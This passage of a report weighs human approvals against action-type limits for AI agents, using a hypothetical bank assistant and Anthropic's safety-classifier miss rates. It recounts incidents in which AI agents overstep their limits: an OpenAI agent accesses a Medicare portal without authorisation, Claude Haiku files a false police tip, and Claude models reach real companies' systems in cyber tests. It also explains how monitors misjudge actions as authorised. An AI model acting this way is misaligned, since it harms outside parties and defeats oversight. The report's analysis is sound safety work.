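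The 17% is very uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. At the bank, that would mean 90 to 300 missed errors a year, so the classifier could meet Rule B's limit or miss three times as many errors as the rule allows. Anthropic explains that the set is small because it consists of dangerous actions that agents attempted in real work. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. It therefore leaves out any actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may well miss those too.

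The miss rate also depends heavily on the type of error. The same classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company, about a third of its miss rate on real overreach. A later version missed 11% of the planted commands in the tester study.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it counted a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Customers give equally loose instructions. "Sort out my bills" probably covers this month's electricity, but it may not cover paying a disputed invoice in full. A fixed rule requiring the customer to name or select the payee would avoid this problem, but it would make the agent less convenient.

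Anthropic says that 17% is an improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with the tester study unless the reviewer is far more attentive than the testers were.

Some of Anthropic's customers have set stricter limits for particular actions. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these examples show that limits by type of action are workable, but not how common or effective they are.

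### How often agents take risky actions

Asking for approval of every action would make more sense if most of what agents do were dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual commands agents use to operate other software, from companies that build agents on Anthropic's models. For the study, Claude rated the risk of each action from 1 to 10 and judged whether it could be undone.

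Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats the figures on human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was. The averages don't show whether the irreversible actions had safeguards.

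Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and undo. The bank's assistant has a different mix of work, and transfers make up almost 5% of its uses. Replies to people in crisis would not count as risky actions in such a study unless the agent also used a tool.

Anthropic advises using the risk scores to compare actions rather than treating them as measurements. It could see each action only in isolation, and it could not tell whether some of the automatic cryptocurrency trades were simulated. Those trades averaged only 2.2, compared with 3.6 for repairs to live web applications and 4.4 for displaying patients' medical records.

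Even with these limits, the data suggest that an agent could ask about every irreversible action and still rarely interrupt people. In the sample, that would mean about 8,000 questions instead of nearly a million.

### Fewer and better questions

People may review approval requests more carefully when they see fewer of them. The testers' falling catch rate suggests this, as does the finding that users routinely approve single commands but reject two in five plans. Neither result tests the idea directly. The tester study did not compare a group that saw few requests with a group that saw many, and plans differ from commands in more ways than how often they appear.

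Asking less often is also not enough by itself, since testers missed 83% of the planted commands even early in a session. The questions have to be easier to answer well. In Claude Code, the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval made up 11%. The bank's agent could similarly ask a question the customer can't answer by habit, such as "Which Sarah?" with both account holders' full names, instead of asking her to approve a completed order.

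Suppose customers caught 13.6% of wrong transfers when the app asked about every one. If it asked only about the 5% of transfers with a warning sign, it would put 25,000 questions a year instead of 500,000. If half of the wrong transfers were among those, customers would have to catch just over 27% of them to do equally well. In general, selective questions catch more errors if

s × c > c₀

where s is the share of errors that the questions cover, c is the catch rate on those questions and c₀ is the catch rate when the app asks about everything. But to meet Rule B's limit through questions alone, s × c would have to reach 90%. The questions would have to cover at least nine in ten errors, which is why the bank also needs automatic gates.

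Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving actions and more on interrupting the agent. They let it work without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, and interrupt it in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that rules should ensure that people can step in, rather than require them to approve every action.

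That suits work that takes an hour and makes a series of reversible changes. A bank transfer may be over in a second, so a customer can interrupt it only if the bank builds in a delay. Companies that sell agents also benefit from a rule that requires fewer approvals. Still, if approvals catch as few errors as the tester study suggests, a legal duty to ask about every action would mostly add clicks without preventing many errors.

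### The Medicare portal

Incidents show whether setting limits by type of action would have covered the action that went wrong. They can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar actions went well.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, and told the responsible agency about the incident on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

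Beforehand, almost anyone would have put this task in the least dangerous class, because looking up health statistics is reading. The Agent Reliability Profile lists reading first among its twelve classes, with "nothing to undo". A stricter limit on payments, messages or deletions would have made no difference. The example also shows that the reading class is too broad, since revealing confidential data to an outsider can't be undone.

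A limit on whose data the agent may read would have covered the case. For example, the agent's connection could have been restricted to a list of approved public sites, regardless of what the agent tried. The bank likewise needs to distinguish a customer's own balance from another customer's, and the database has to enforce that distinction.

A release limit would not have helped either, because OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened during internal training and evaluation, and Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Limits on actions therefore have to apply as soon as an agent can reach real systems, even during what the company considers a test.

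OpenAI's chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model uses the internet improperly (Xinhua, *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). This should shorten such incidents, but staff responding to an alarm may be too late to prevent the first unauthorised access.

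### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

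The class of the police tip depends on how one describes the action. It looks like harmless web browsing when described as part of a project to generate practice tasks. Classified by effect, it is a message to an outside party and comes close to an official filing, which is among the strictest classes in the Agent Reliability Profile. If Anthropic had classified actions by effect and blocked form submissions on live websites, the tip would not have gone out.

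A person's approval might have worked less well, because someone who had to approve hundreds of forms a day could have approved this one too. An instruction to the model isn't reliable either. Fortune reports a separate case in which Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This bans a whole class of action, whatever the measured failure rate. The ban makes Anthropic's tests somewhat less realistic, but no customer loses a service,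 so it is much easier to justify than a ban on the bank's transfers would be.

### Tests that reached real systems

In a more serious group of incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026 and a fourth in September. In one, the model mistook a real company for the test's fictional target because their names were similar, much as the bank's agent might confuse two payees called Sarah.

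The testers had in effect classed these actions as having no consequences, because they believed everything would happen in a simulation. A strict limit for real attacks and a loose one for simulated attacks would have failed for the same reason, since the loose limit would have applied to real attacks. The class of an action has to depend on what the agent can actually reach, and someone has to check that before the test begins.

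Anthropic later ran auto mode's classifiers on the records of the first three incidents it disclosed, and they would have blocked two. Three cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are a reminder that a check that stops most bad actions can still let a very serious one through. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as planned. The equivalent for the bank is to test its agent with a copy of the payment system that cannot move real money.
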